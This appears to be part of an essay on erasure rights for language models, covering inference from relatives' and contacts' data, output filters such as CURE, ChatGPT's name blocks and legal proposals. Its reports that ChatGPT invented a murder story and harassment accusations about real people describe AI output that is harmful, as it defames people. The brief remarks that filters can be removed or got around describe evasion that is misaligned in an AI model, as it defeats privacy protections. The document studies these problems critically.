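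Bagrow and colleagues don't compare the gains over the controls, which would be fairer, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The contacts' limit is 9.6 percentage points above the controls, and adding the user's own posts raises the difference to 12.8 points. Real contacts therefore supply about three quarters of the gain over strangers, though the margins of error for the two higher limits alone would allow anything from about 60% to 90%. Three quarters is still a lot for a platform to keep about someone who has deleted everything, so the result supports the second view, but less strongly than the headline figure does.

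All these percentages are also upper limits. Someone who always chose evenly among 97 words would have an entropy of 6.6 bits, the same as a typical user in the study, but the best possible guess would be right only about 1% of the time. For real text, the achievable accuracy lies somewhere between that 1% and the limit given by Fano's inequality. The gap between the limit and the achievable accuracy may differ between a user's own posts and their contacts' posts, so the ratio of two limits need not equal the ratio of the accuracies.

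The study counts correct words rather than private facts, so a correct guess of "the" counts as much as one of "Gothenburg". Its users wrote about 26,800 words each on average, so an entropy of 6.6 bits implies an average match length of only about 2.2 words. Much of the measured predictability must therefore come from short, common phrases. But Jonas could tell the world where Mara lives in a single sentence that hardly affects her average predictability, so the 95% figure could also understate what she loses.

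Bagrow and colleagues suggest that a platform could infer facts about a user by training a language model to write in the user's voice and checking how likely it is to make particular statements about a political party, but they did not test this. None of the 927 users they studied had left Twitter, so some of the contacts' posts were part of conversations with them. Contacts who mentioned a user more often were better predictors of that user. The researchers acknowledge that contacts may write differently after someone leaves, and that a platform's inferences from their posts may become outdated.

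### Shadow profiles

A *shadow profile* is a profile of someone who does not use a service, built from data that its users supply. Research on shadow profiles is closer to Mara's concern because it tests whether other people's data reveal particular facts.

The term became widely known in 2013, when a bug revealed that Facebook was storing email addresses and phone numbers from contact lists that other people had uploaded. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2014) reports that Facebook officials said this did not breach anyone's privacy, because members had submitted the data voluntarily and it therefore belonged to Facebook. This reasoning, like the own-data view, counts only the decision of the person who supplied the data.

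In *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)*, Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) combined friendships between members of a social network with the members' email contacts outside it. They could then infer a substantial proportion of the relationships between people who had never joined.

Sarigol and colleagues tried to predict sexual orientation using an archive of Friendster, an early social network, with 3.4 million public profiles and 11 million friendships. Many profiles stated the member's gender and romantic interests, which the researchers used to assign a rough category. They counted a man as gay, for example, if he had expressed interest only in men.

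Sarigol and colleagues first tested *partial* shadow profiles, in which a platform infers something that a member has chosen not to share. Among about a million members who had stated their interests, they hid the answers of a random group and trained a classifier to predict the hidden answers from people up to three friendships away. They then tested *full* shadow profiles, which describe people who have not joined. Friendster numbered its accounts in the order people joined, so they could treat early accounts as members and later ones as outsiders. They assumed that 50%, 70% or 90% of members had shared their contact lists, and predicted each outsider's orientation from the members who knew that person.

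They scored the predictions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for predictions no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. Their "privacy leak factor" is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, or how much kappa would rise as the share of people disclosing or joining went from none to all. For partial profiles, the factor was 0.24 for gay men and 0.02 for straight men. For full profiles, the average was between 0.12 and 0.16, depending on how many members shared their contacts.

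These numbers are modest, and the results differed greatly between people. In the partial test, up to 60% of the women the classifier labelled as gay were gay, but it found only 2% to 4% of all the gay women. In the full test, the leak factor for gay women was indistinguishable from zero, while for bisexual women it was at least 0.30. Outsiders with more friends on Friendster were easier to classify, especially if those friends were well connected. Gay men were easier to identify if more of their friends were gay. When only about a tenth of their friends were gay, the classifier found 9% of these men. The partial test relied on people who had stated their interests, and people who keep theirs private may have different friends.

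In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) returned to Friendster with a simpler method based on outsiders' friends, and added relationship status to the attributes predicted. Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, explain that predictions improved as the network grew and as more members disclosed information, and that each strengthened the other's effect. So Jonas's decision to upload his address book reveals more about Mara if many of her other friends have joined too.

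Garcia, Goel and colleagues (2018) came closer to the question of where Mara lives when they predicted Twitter users' cities from those of their contacts, in *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network*. They started with 1,017 randomly chosen users and 68,447 accounts that these users had mentioned at least four times. They could locate 630 of the users. For each, they considered only contacts who had joined Twitter before the user did and had used its phone app, which they took as a sign of having shared a contact list. They then predicted that the user lived in the most common city among those contacts.

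The median error was 68.7 km, and the predicted city was right 32% of the time. Guesses based on random users from around the world had a median error of 6,308.9 km, but that is easy to beat, since naming the right country would usually be enough. Methods that use everything on Twitter, including the person's own data, are a better comparison. Garcia and colleagues put the typical errors of these methods between 28.3 and 57.2 km. Leaving out the person's own data therefore made the prediction only somewhat worse.

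Garcia and colleagues also tried to predict the content of users' short biographies. Their predictions were no better than chance across all users, and were better than chance only for those with more contacts than average. They stress that they found evidence that a platform could build shadow profiles, but none that such profiles exist.

A social network also has a list of who knows whom, which a language model's training data may lack. Garcia and colleagues had to approximate that list from the users' own later tweets. A language model would have to work out from the text that Jonas Lind is Mara's brother. If it can, it may not need to predict her city from his, because his posts name hers.

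### After someone leaves

A platform may be able to infer less about a former user as time passes. In *Privacy Shadow*, Brugere and Berger-Wolf (2020) measured how long such inference remains possible. They removed a person from a network, kept a record of that person's neighbours, and used the neighbours' later activity to predict the person's own. The "privacy shadow" ends when these predictions are no better than predictions based on the population as a whole.

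How long people stayed predictable varied a great deal. On Last.fm, a music site, more than a quarter of users stayed predictable for as long as the data allowed, in some cases about ten years. In AMiner, a database of academic papers, nearly three quarters of authors did too, with Brugere and Berger-Wolf predicting their later topics from one year's co-authors. But the AMiner figure overstates how well this worked, because the population-based predictions used for comparison were so poor that almost anything would beat them. On MovieLens, a film-rating site, 96% of users stopped being predictable within about six months or had never been predictable.

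The Last.fm result supports the second view less strongly than it appears to. Its "neighbours" were people with similar taste in music, whom Brugere and Berger-Wolf found by comparing listening histories, including that of the person who later left. The company derived its list of Mara's nearest matches from her own data, so it would have to erase the list along with her history under Garg and colleagues' definition of deletion. The AMiner result does not have this problem, because Mara's co-authors would still have their joint papers on their own records.

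### Friends or people like them

Skeptics of the second view can reply that these studies mostly measure resemblance. Friends tend to be alike, so a prediction based on Mara's friends may show only what people like Mara do, and a platform could make it without knowing anything about her in particular. Bagrow and colleagues accept that observational data make it hard to separate influence between friends from similarity.

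Studies of location data have tested how well strangers' data can replace friends' data in predicting a person's movements. In *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility*, Chen, Kelty and colleagues (2021) applied Bagrow and colleagues' method to three services on which people recorded the places they visited. They compared each user's friends with strangers who had often been at the same place as the user within the same hour.

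On Weeplaces, one of the services, an ideal method could predict on average at most 47.05% of a user's next places from the user's own history. The extrapolated limit was 44.32% using friends' data and 39.79% using strangers' data, or 94% and 85% of the limit using the user's own history. On average, the three strangers whose visits overlapped most with the user's were more informative than the user's closest friend. Strangers who visited the same places hours earlier or later were about as informative as those who were there at the same time. The information therefore seems to come from shared places rather than from people knowing each other.

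If strangers can stand in for friends, as Chen and colleagues report, Mara's own deletion achieves even less than Bagrow and colleagues' figures suggest. It would not help much if Jonas and all her friends deleted their data too, because people with similar habits would remain. A supporter of the own-data view could add that when a prediction works equally well with strangers' data, it is odd to say that those data "keep Mara in" the model.

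However, Chen and colleagues chose the strangers by comparing their visits with the user's. A company that had deleted Mara's history would not know which strangers to follow, unless it had kept a list of them. Friends are easier to find, because their accounts show the connection.

More data also do not always make people easier to predict. Xu, Bi and colleagues describe a study by Teixeira and colleagues that combined people's recorded visits on Instagram and Foursquare. Combining the records did not make people's next locations significantly more predictable, apparently because people used the two services differently.

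The results support a limited version of the second view. Other people's data can be used to predict a person's home city or sexual orientation much better than chance if that person has many contacts, but may reveal little about someone who has few contacts or whose friends are unlike them. Deletion therefore helps some people more than others, and those who ask for it are unlikely to know in advance how much it will help them.

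### Inherited illness

Inherited disease is the clearest case for the second view because similarity between friends can't explain it. Suppose that one person in 5,000 carries the gene variant that causes Huntington's disease. Someone who knows nothing about Mara's family would put her chance of carrying it at 0.02%. If that person then reads a post by Mara's mother, Eva, about having Huntington's, the estimate rises by a factor of 2,500 to 50%, or somewhat less if Mara has reached an age by which symptoms would usually have appeared. The same post from a stranger would not change the estimate.

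The accuracy measures in the earlier studies would not detect this. Before reading Eva's post, a person who guessed that Mara did not carry the variant would have a 99.98% chance of being right. Afterwards, either guess would have a 50% chance. Mara's status has become harder to predict, with the entropy of the answer rising from about 0.003 bits to 1 bit. Yet a 50% risk of a fatal disease is something she might want to keep from an employer or an insurer.

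Later disclosures can change the estimate again. If Mara had a daughter who posted that she had tested positive for the variant, anyone who knew about Eva could be almost certain that Mara carried it too, even if Mara had never taken the test and had decided that she did not want to know. *Privacy Self-Management and the Issue of Privacy Externalities* (De Brouwer, 2019) lists sharing one's genetic information among the ordinary practices that affect other people's privacy.

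A DNA database can also identify people who never gave it a sample. In *Identity Inference of Genomic Data Using Long-Range Familial Searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) analysed data from 1.28 million customers of consumer DNA tests. They estimated that about 60% of searches for a person of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative, and that a database covering only 2% of a population would contain such a relative for nearly everyone in that population. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, so an investigator can use family trees to list the people the DNA might belong to, then narrow the list by age, sex and where they live.

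If Mara deleted her profile from a DNA database, she would still be identifiable as long as one of these relatives stayed in it. The comparison with language models is limited, because the investigator needs a sample of the unknown person's DNA and a language model has nothing comparable. But the study does show how few people have to take part to expose almost everyone else.

In Mara's case, the inference depends on both Eva's post and Jonas's posts. If no other text contains the same facts, removing either source from the training data would prevent a model from connecting Mara with the disease. Eva or Jonas could ask for this removal, but deleting Mara's own data would make no difference.

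This is a strong reason to think Mara's request can't succeed on its own, and a weaker reason to let her erase her mother's account of the illness. The family could make a joint request, but Eva would have to give up her post, and Mara might have to explain to her mother why she wanted the account gone.

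## The view that a model only has to stop talking about the person

A filter on the model's answers could protect Mara without removing Eva's post. On the third view, this is all Mara needs. She is harmed when a stranger, an employer or an insurer learns something about her from an answer, and parameters that never lead to such an answer don't harm her. The developer has therefore forgotten her once its system stops producing information about her.

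This view is attractive mainly because a filter can cover so much. It can block "Gothenburg" whether the model learned it from Mara's blog or from Jonas's posts. It can also block an estimate of her risk of Huntington's disease. Removing her blog from the training data would prevent neither output. A filter can also stop false claims that the model made up, which may have no source text to put in a forget set.

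In July 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, brought four academic researchers together with privacy regulators. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, report the group's view that most developers relied on filters and did not yet routinely unlearn data by retraining models or editing their parameters. This is informed opinion from a small group, two of whom had co-written Bogen and colleagues' paper. One reason the group gave was that developers may update an existing model rather than train a new one. Mara could therefore wait a long time for a retrained model, but a filter could start working the same day.

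But a filter doesn't help someone who objects to the use of their words in training. Bogen and colleagues point out that a deletion request may have nothing to do with a model's outputs. If Mara minds that a company trained a commercial product on her blog, she will still mind even if the product never mentions her.

### The comparison with search engines

The right to be forgotten began as a form of suppression. Mario Costeja González complained that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of property to recover his social security debts. In its 2014 *Google Spain* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a search engine can be required to remove such links from the results for a person's name, even if the newspaper published the pages lawfully and keeps them online. People could still find the notices by searching for something else.

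The French data protection regulator wanted Google to delist results worldwide, but in 2019 the court ruled that EU law does not require this. EU law requires delisting on the search engine's versions for all member states, along with measures that at least seriously discourage people in the EU from getting around it. It does not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide delisting. A developer could do the same by applying Mara's block only to users in the EU, but someone in Canada could then still get answers about her.

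Blocking a model's answer differs from delisting a search result in two ways. When Google delists a newspaper page, the information stays with a publisher that has its own reasons for keeping it, whereas a developer that blocks an answer holds both the information and the filter. A search engine also sends people to pages they have to read, while a chatbot can combine several sources into one answer.

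But chatbots and search engines are becoming more alike. In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* reports that ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, far above the 45 million threshold. The Act is separate from the law on erasure, so the classification does not by itself give Mara a right to delisting.

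### From a request to a block

Suppose Mara Lind asks the developer to block output about her. The developer first has to confirm her identity, as OpenAI does, and work out which person named Mara Lind the model is describing.

The developer then stores an exclusion entry. The simplest entry is a name, such as "Mara Lind". A more precise entry lists the facts to withhold, such as her home city, and still lets the model discuss her concerts.

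When a user sends a message, software can compare it with the entries before the model receives it. This takes little computation, but it misses questions that don't mention her. If someone asks which music teachers in Gothenburg write blogs, her name appears only in the answer, so the system also needs to check the answer before the user sees it. If it finds a match, it can refuse to respond or rewrite the answer without the protected information.

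### Correcting answers against a list

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, describe a system called CURE that checks answers for facts instead of names. Its goal is to meet this condition while keeping the model about as capable as before:

Pr[*y* reveals *k* | *x*] ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is any question, *y* is the answer, *k* is any fact on the exclusion list, and *ε* is a small probability. Unlike retraining equivalence, this is an absolute limit. With *ε* = 0.01, the model may answer "Gothenburg" at most one time in a hundred, even if a retrained model would give that answer more often.

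CURE lets the model draft an answer first. If a user asks where Jonas Lind's sister lives, the draft might be "Jonas Lind's sister, Mara, lives in Gothenburg." CURE then searches the exclusion list for the entries most similar to the question and draft together. It uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Here, the results might include the entry "Where does Mara Lind live? Gothenburg."

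A *corrector* then compares the draft with these entries. The corrector is the same model with a small set of extra parameters switched on. It produces one score for "leak", *z*₁, and another for "no leak", *z*₂, and flags the draft if

1 / (1 + exp(*z*₂ − *z*₁)) > *τ*

where *τ* (tau) is a threshold between 0 and 1. With scores of 3 and 1, the left-hand side is 0.88, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the draft. The corrector then rewrites it. If the score is below the threshold, the user gets the draft unchanged.

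Kim and colleagues trained the corrector partly on pairs of GPT-4o answers, one with a leak and one without. They trained it to compare drafts with whatever entries it receives, so a new erasure request can be handled by adding an entry, without further training.

CURE was tested on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, using an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had learned the answers. The system had to withhold the answers to 400 questions. GPT-4o also wrote five indirect versions of each question without the author's name, such as one about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". GPT-4o then judged whether each response leaked anything a reader could not infer from the question.

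Kim and colleagues compared CURE with two simpler safeguards. One was an instruction telling the model that it knew nothing about the subject. The other, ECO, detects sensitive questions and scrambles them before they reach the model. The researchers also tested a model that had never been trained on the 400 answers.

| System | Leaks on direct questions | Leaks on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
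| No protection | 98.25% | 15.60% |
| Instruction to the model | 58.50% | 22.35% |
| ECO | 12.75% | 13.85% |
| CURE | 2.25% | 4.80% |
| Model trained without the answers | 23.75% | 3.60% |

ECO worked fairly well when the question named the author, but barely helped when it did not. CURE reduced leaks on indirect questions from 312 to 96 out of 2,000. Even the unprotected model leaked on few of these questions, partly because a vague description can fit several authors. CURE left the model's scores on other questions unchanged but made it take 1.32 times as long to respond.

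On direct questions, CURE even leaked less than the model trained without the answers, which could often guess them because the invented authors followed similar patterns. This is good evidence for the third view, but the test favoured CURE. Its corrector had trained on other authors from the same benchmark, and the exclusion list contained exactly the facts tested. A real person's exclusion list would probably be less complete.

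The rewriting is more worrying. In one example, the original answer correctly says that an author's father is a civil engineer, and the corrected answer says he is a renowned artist. This is harmless because the family is invented, but if a system hid Mara's home by saying she lives in Malmö, it would protect her privacy by publishing a false statement about her. It would be better for the corrector to say that it can't provide the information.

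### The names ChatGPT would not produce

The blocks users discovered in ChatGPT in late 2024 were much cruder. According to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*, ChatGPT refused to respond and ended the chat if a prompt contained "David Mayer" anywhere. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists five other names that had a similar effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

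Some of these people had complained. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue after ChatGPT listed him among people found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). Turley, an American law professor, had objected to apparently invented accusations of sexual harassment. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to delete ChatGPT's data about him. But The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) reports that Zittrain, a Harvard professor, had not asked for a block. Nobody seemed to know why Faber was on the list.

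Many people share the name David Mayer. One was a theatre professor in Manchester who had trouble with travel and banking in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether this was connected with ChatGPT's block on the name. Another possible target was the environmentalist David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied asking for a block. ZME Science reports that ChatGPT would discuss "David de Rothschild" at length but crash when it reached the exact words "David Mayer". The block therefore seems to have matched the words rather than any particular person.

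OpenAI lifted the block and said a tool had flagged the name by mistake. The other names in *The Independent*'s report, "ChatGPT is refusing to say five things", remained blocked. Turley complained to *The New York Times* that he had been "effectively erased" after reporting an error.

A system that checks facts could treat namesakes more fairly. It could withhold one David Mayer's address and still answer questions about another's work on theatre history. But to tell them apart, the developer would need to store more about the person it is protecting.

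Techdirt argues that blocking names is not a sustainable way for companies to avoid legal threats, and that people who publish a chatbot's claims without checking them should be liable instead. Holding publishers liable is a reasonable answer to some complaints about false statements, but it would not help Mara, because anyone who checked whether she lives in Gothenburg would find that she does.

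### Blocking false information

The privacy organisation noyb has challenged OpenAI's reliance on blocking in two complaints. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes the first, in which ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune (2024) confirmed that this was Max Schrems, noyb's founder. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block responses to prompts containing Schrems's name only by blocking all information about him. Blocking everything is an excessive way to remove one wrong date, especially for someone whose work is of public interest.

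The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him. *AI hallucinations* (noyb, 2025) reports that ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The false story included his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children. ChatGPT later began searching the web for information about people and stopped producing the story about Holmen.

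noyb argues that this is not enough because the false information may still be in the system, and data protection law covers information that a company holds as well as information it shares. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and train the model further to eliminate such errors.

In Holmen's case, supporters of suppression can fairly reply that the model may have put the story together while answering, so there was no record of the murders to delete. Blocking the output would then solve the whole problem, as long as the block worked however the question was asked. This argument is harder to make about Schrems's date of birth, because ChatGPT's repeated errors might reflect something stable in its parameters.

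Neither complaint has produced a ruling on whether blocking satisfies the law. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* listed the Schrems complaint as pending in late 2025, and noyb listed the Holmen complaint, on which the Irish regulator now leads, as pending in November 2026.

### The list of things to hide

For a name filter, the developer can keep just a name. CURE needs readable facts, so Mara's entry might include her city, her mother's illness and her brother's name. If thousands of people made similar requests, the exclusion list would become a single collection of the facts they most wanted to hide. Someone who stole it could learn more than the model would have revealed.

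The usual reply is that a company also has to keep phone numbers to maintain a do-not-call list. A developer can restrict access to the exclusion list, use it for nothing else, and store each name as a hash, a code that is easy to compute from the name but hard to reverse. Hashing gives limited protection, because a thief could compute the codes for likely names and look for matches. The reply is convincing when the list contains only names, but much weaker when it contains illnesses.

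A visible block can also draw attention to the person. After users noticed the problem with "David Mayer", they looked for other blocked names and speculated about the reasons. A developer could reduce this risk by making the model respond as it does when it has no information about someone.

### Answers that never name her

Supporters of suppression can reply that delisting, like a name filter, misses descriptions such as "Jonas Lind's sister", since Google only has to remove links from searches for the person's name. But someone who searches for Jonas still has to read the pages that come up, while a chatbot can answer a question about his sister directly. CURE's results suggest that checking the facts in an answer would stop many of these disclosures, though not all.

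Inferences are harder to block. One answer may identify Mara as Eva's daughter, and another may mention that Eva has Huntington's disease. Neither includes Mara's risk, so a system that checks each answer separately could allow both. To prevent the inference reliably, the developer would have to hide either the family relationship or Eva's illness from everyone. Eva could keep her post, but the model could no longer help other patients find it. Suppression therefore reduces the conflict between Mara and her mother but does not end it.

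### Models that run without the filter

A filter is separate from the model itself, so if a developer publishes the model's parameters, users can run it without the filter. CURE does not solve this, because its corrector leaves the original parameters unchanged and users can leave the corrector off. One expert at Gray and Smith's roundtable argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it routinely outputs, partly because people can also get around filters on systems that the developer controls.

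The best reply is that each company offering a service to the public should run its own filter, just as each search engine handles its own delisting requests. This could work for a few large chatbots. But Mara would have to send requests to every company that used the model, and the filters would do nothing about people who ran it privately. A developer could instead train the model to withhold facts about her, but it is unclear whether that training would hide them reliably.

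### Facts that come from the prompt

Even a model that has truly lost some information can use it again when a user supplies it. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, call this "ununlearning". It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to carry out a task from a description in the prompt. They write it roughly as

*M*(*X*) ≈ *M*′(*prompt* + *X*)

With a suitable prompt, a model that has unlearned some material responds to that material much as the original model did.

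Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned what a tiger is. It still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and it can't lose "big" and "striped" without also losing what it knows about zebras. A user can define a tiger as a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. This would work even with a model that had never seen the word "tiger". They conclude that developers need to filter prompts and outputs even if unlearning is perfect, though they expect filters to be imperfect too.

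Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, and concerns dangerous knowledge such as how to make weapons. They explicitly leave out unlearning for privacy. The difference matters because a model can work out what a tiger is from general concepts, but not that Mara lives in Gothenburg. If a user has to supply that fact, the model reveals nothing by repeating it. Her risk of Huntington's disease is more like the tiger example, because if a user mentions her mother's illness, the model can work out the risk from general genetics.

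When a chatbot searches the web, however, the system adds the pages it finds to the user's prompt. Even if a developer retrained the model without Mara's blog, Jonas's posts or Eva's post, the chatbot could still find Jonas's page and report where Mara lives. To prevent that, the developer would have to keep the page out of the chatbot's search results for her name, or check the answer before the user sees it.

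## The view that law should govern inferences instead of deletion

If an insurer turns Mara down because her mother has Huntington's disease, the harm to her is the same whether the insurer learned of the illness from a language model, a web search or a neighbour. Deleting her blog would not prevent this, and a filter on one chatbot would cover only one of the insurer's possible sources. On the fourth view, lawmakers should regulate what organisations infer about people and how they use those inferences. In *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control*, Solove and Hartzog (2024) argue more generally that giving individuals more power over their data can't protect privacy, and that the law should instead create a social structure that keeps the collection, use and disclosure of personal data under control.

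### What a few people disclose about everyone

The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few had effectively told it by joining its baby shower registry. Target's analysts looked for distinctive habits in those women's purchases, then searched other customers' records for the same habits. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014) use this example in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* to explain what they call the "tyranny of the minority". When a few people agree to disclose something, a company can infer it about everyone who resembles them in more visible ways, whether or not they know each other.

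A customer gained little by staying off the registry. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that withholding consent matters less as the people who do consent approach a representative sample. A customer who joined the registry and later asked Target to delete her entry would also gain little, because the pattern the analysts found would hardly change without her. But Target also needed each customer's shopping record to apply the pattern to her, so a customer who could erase that record would have been protected. The argument is therefore stronger against deleting one person's training data than against deleting the data a company uses to judge that person.

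Barocas and Nissenbaum model their remedy on medical research. Before a hospital asks patients to join a risky study, its researchers must convince experts and a review board that the risks are reasonable. Consent is the last of several safeguards. Similarly, before asking anyone to consent, a company that wanted to deploy a language model would have to convince outside reviewers that, for instance, letting the model estimate the health of named people was worth the risk.

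### Two siblings and the price of data

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) model the problem economically in *Too Much Data*. In their model, a platform pays users for data to estimate a trait of each user, and one user's data also help it estimate the traits of others.

Suppose the trait is a score for the risk of heart disease, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Mara's and Jonas's scores are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the best estimate of one from the other lies on a straight line. Their correlation is 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the scores rise and fall exactly together. If the platform learns Jonas's score exactly, its estimate for Mara and the variance that remains are

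estimate = 100 + 0.8 × (Jonas's score − 100)

remaining variance = (1 − 0.8²) × 15² = 0.36 × 225 = 81

The variance was 225 before, so Jonas's score removed 64% of it. If he scores 130, the estimate for Mara is 124, with a standard deviation of 9. The platform can be 95% confident that her score is between 106 and 142. Before, it could say only that her score was probably between 71 and 129. If Mara refuses to share her own score, she protects the remaining 36% of the variance.

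The platform can also pay Mara less for her data if Jonas has shared his. Let *v* be the payment that would just compensate her if the platform went from knowing nothing about her score to knowing it exactly. The platform makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, so it pays the least she will accept. That is *v* if Jonas has kept his score private, but only 0.36*v* if he has shared it, because the platform's uncertainty about her score, measured as variance, is already down to 36% of its original level. The price falls by 64% even though she cares about her privacy as much as before. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that low prices for data are poor evidence that people don't value privacy.

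In their own model, data are less precise. What each user shares is the trait plus random noise, which in the two-person example has the same variance as the trait. If *L* is the share of Mara's variance that other people's data have already removed, the price of her data is

*v* × (1 − *L*)² / (2 − *L*)

With no data from Jonas, *L* is 0 and Mara gets 0.5*v*. With his data, *L* is 0.8² / 2, or 0.32, and she gets about 0.275*v*. When both siblings sell, their data explain about 59.5% of the variance in Mara's trait. Her payment covers the 27.5 percentage points that her own data added, but nobody compensates her for the 32 points that came from Jonas's data, which the platform gets even if she refuses to sell.

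| Correlation between the siblings | Variance in Mara's trait removed by Jonas's exact score | Price of Mara's exact score afterwards | Total price of both siblings' noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | *v* | *v* |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.75*v* | 0.82*v* |
| 0.8 | 64% | 0.36*v* | 0.55*v* |
| 0.9 | 81% | 0.19*v* | 0.44*v* |

Noisy data from one sibling cost 0.5*v* at any correlation, so above a correlation of about 0.85, the platform pays less for both siblings' data than for one's. At 0.8, it buys both siblings' data even if each sibling values privacy at twice what the information is worth to the platform. The siblings then lose more than the platform gains. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms doesn't solve this problem, and that in some cases people would be better off without a market in data.

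A correlation of 0.8 is higher than siblings would have on most traits. At 0.3, Jonas's exact score would remove only 9% of the variance in Mara's. But weak sources add up. The exact scores of ten people who each have a correlation of 0.3 with Mara and 0.1 with one another would together remove 47%. The prices are less relevant to her blog, because a developer that collects text from the web usually pays its writers nothing. They are more relevant to a free chatbot whose users provide data in exchange for the service.

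The model supports this view's account of the problem better than it supports the solution. Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxes on data and a mediator who would remove from each person's data whatever predicts other people. In the example with exact scores, measured from the average, the mediator would pass on Jonas's score minus 0.8 times Mara's. That figure reveals nothing about Mara, but it explains only 36% of the variance in Jonas's own score, and the mediator needs Mara's score to calculate it. It is hard to see how anyone could do this subtraction on text, such as a post about a sister's move to Gothenburg.

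### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that European law gives people some control over the data an organisation collects about them but very little over how it evaluates them. They propose a right that would apply directly to "high-risk inferences". An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to, or if it is a hard-to-verify prediction or opinion that an organisation uses for an important decision.

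Before drawing such inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for them and why the inferences are relevant and acceptable for its purpose. It would also have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Germany once had similar rules for credit scoring, which required sound statistical methods and banned predictions based only on a person's address.

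An inference can be accurate and still be unreasonable. Suppose an insurer wants a language model to assess applicants using their relatives' posts. The insurer could probably show that the genetics are reliable, though it would also have to show that the model rarely confuses one Eva Lind with another. It would be much harder to explain why a post on a patients' forum is an acceptable basis for deciding whether to insure the writer's daughter.

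The right would cover inferences from any kind of data, including anonymised data and data about other people. Wachter and Mittelstadt say they do not mean to give anyone rights over other people's data. Eva could keep her post, but Mara would still have a claim against an insurer that used it to draw inferences about her.

Mara could also contest an inference after the insurer had drawn it. This is simple when a company wrongly infers that someone owns a home, because that person can prove otherwise. Someone predicted to default on a loan within five years cannot disprove the prediction. They can argue that the data are irrelevant or supply more data, but the company would not have to change its prediction. Mara's position is worse in one respect, because a genetic test could prove that she does not carry the variant, but taking it to challenge the insurer's estimate might tell her something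 she would rather not know.

### Data as a relation between people

Viljoen (2021) doubts that individual rights are suited to this problem at all. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* imagines Adam, a former gang member who posts a photograph of his tattoo on a website for enthusiasts. He labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping it will help identify other members. A company buys the website and uses its pictures to develop a tattoo recognition program, which the police use to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Giving Adam a stronger right to withdraw his picture would not help Ben, because Adam is happy with how the company used it.

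Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company "vertical" and the relation between Adam and Ben "horizontal". The horizontal relation also links everyone whose pictures went into the program with everyone who has a similar tattoo. Each person's interest in any one picture may be weak, but there are many such interests, and no contract between Adam and the company represents them. Eva and Mara are in much the same position as Adam and Ben, because Eva chose to publish her post and Mara bears some of the consequences.

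Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate. A company deploying a language model would have to follow their decisions even if everyone who supplied data had agreed to something else. Viljoen thinks data use can be wrong because it creates or worsens social inequality, as well as because it reduces individual autonomy. On that standard, a public body could let a health service use posts like Eva's to plan clinics while forbidding insurers to use them to refuse cover, whereas a deletion request would take the post away from both.

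This proposal also has risks. Viljoen recognises that data use benefits some people and harms others, and that minority interests may need special concern. Families with Huntington's disease are a very small minority, and a majority that benefits from cheaper insurance might not vote to protect them.

### Models with no fixed purpose

These proposals are hard to apply to a language model, because whether an inference is acceptable depends largely on its purpose. An insurer's purpose is clear, but a general-purpose model can write code, plan holidays and answer questions about Jonas Lind's sister, so its developer can't justify each possible inference in advance.

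Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, propose restricting the reuse of trained models as well as training data. Mühlhoff warns in heise online's *Philosopher* that companies could use models from medical research or marketing to evaluate job applicants. Restricting reuse makes sense for a model with one intended use. For a general-purpose model, a broad purpose such as "answering questions" would exclude almost nothing, and a narrow one would make the product illegal.

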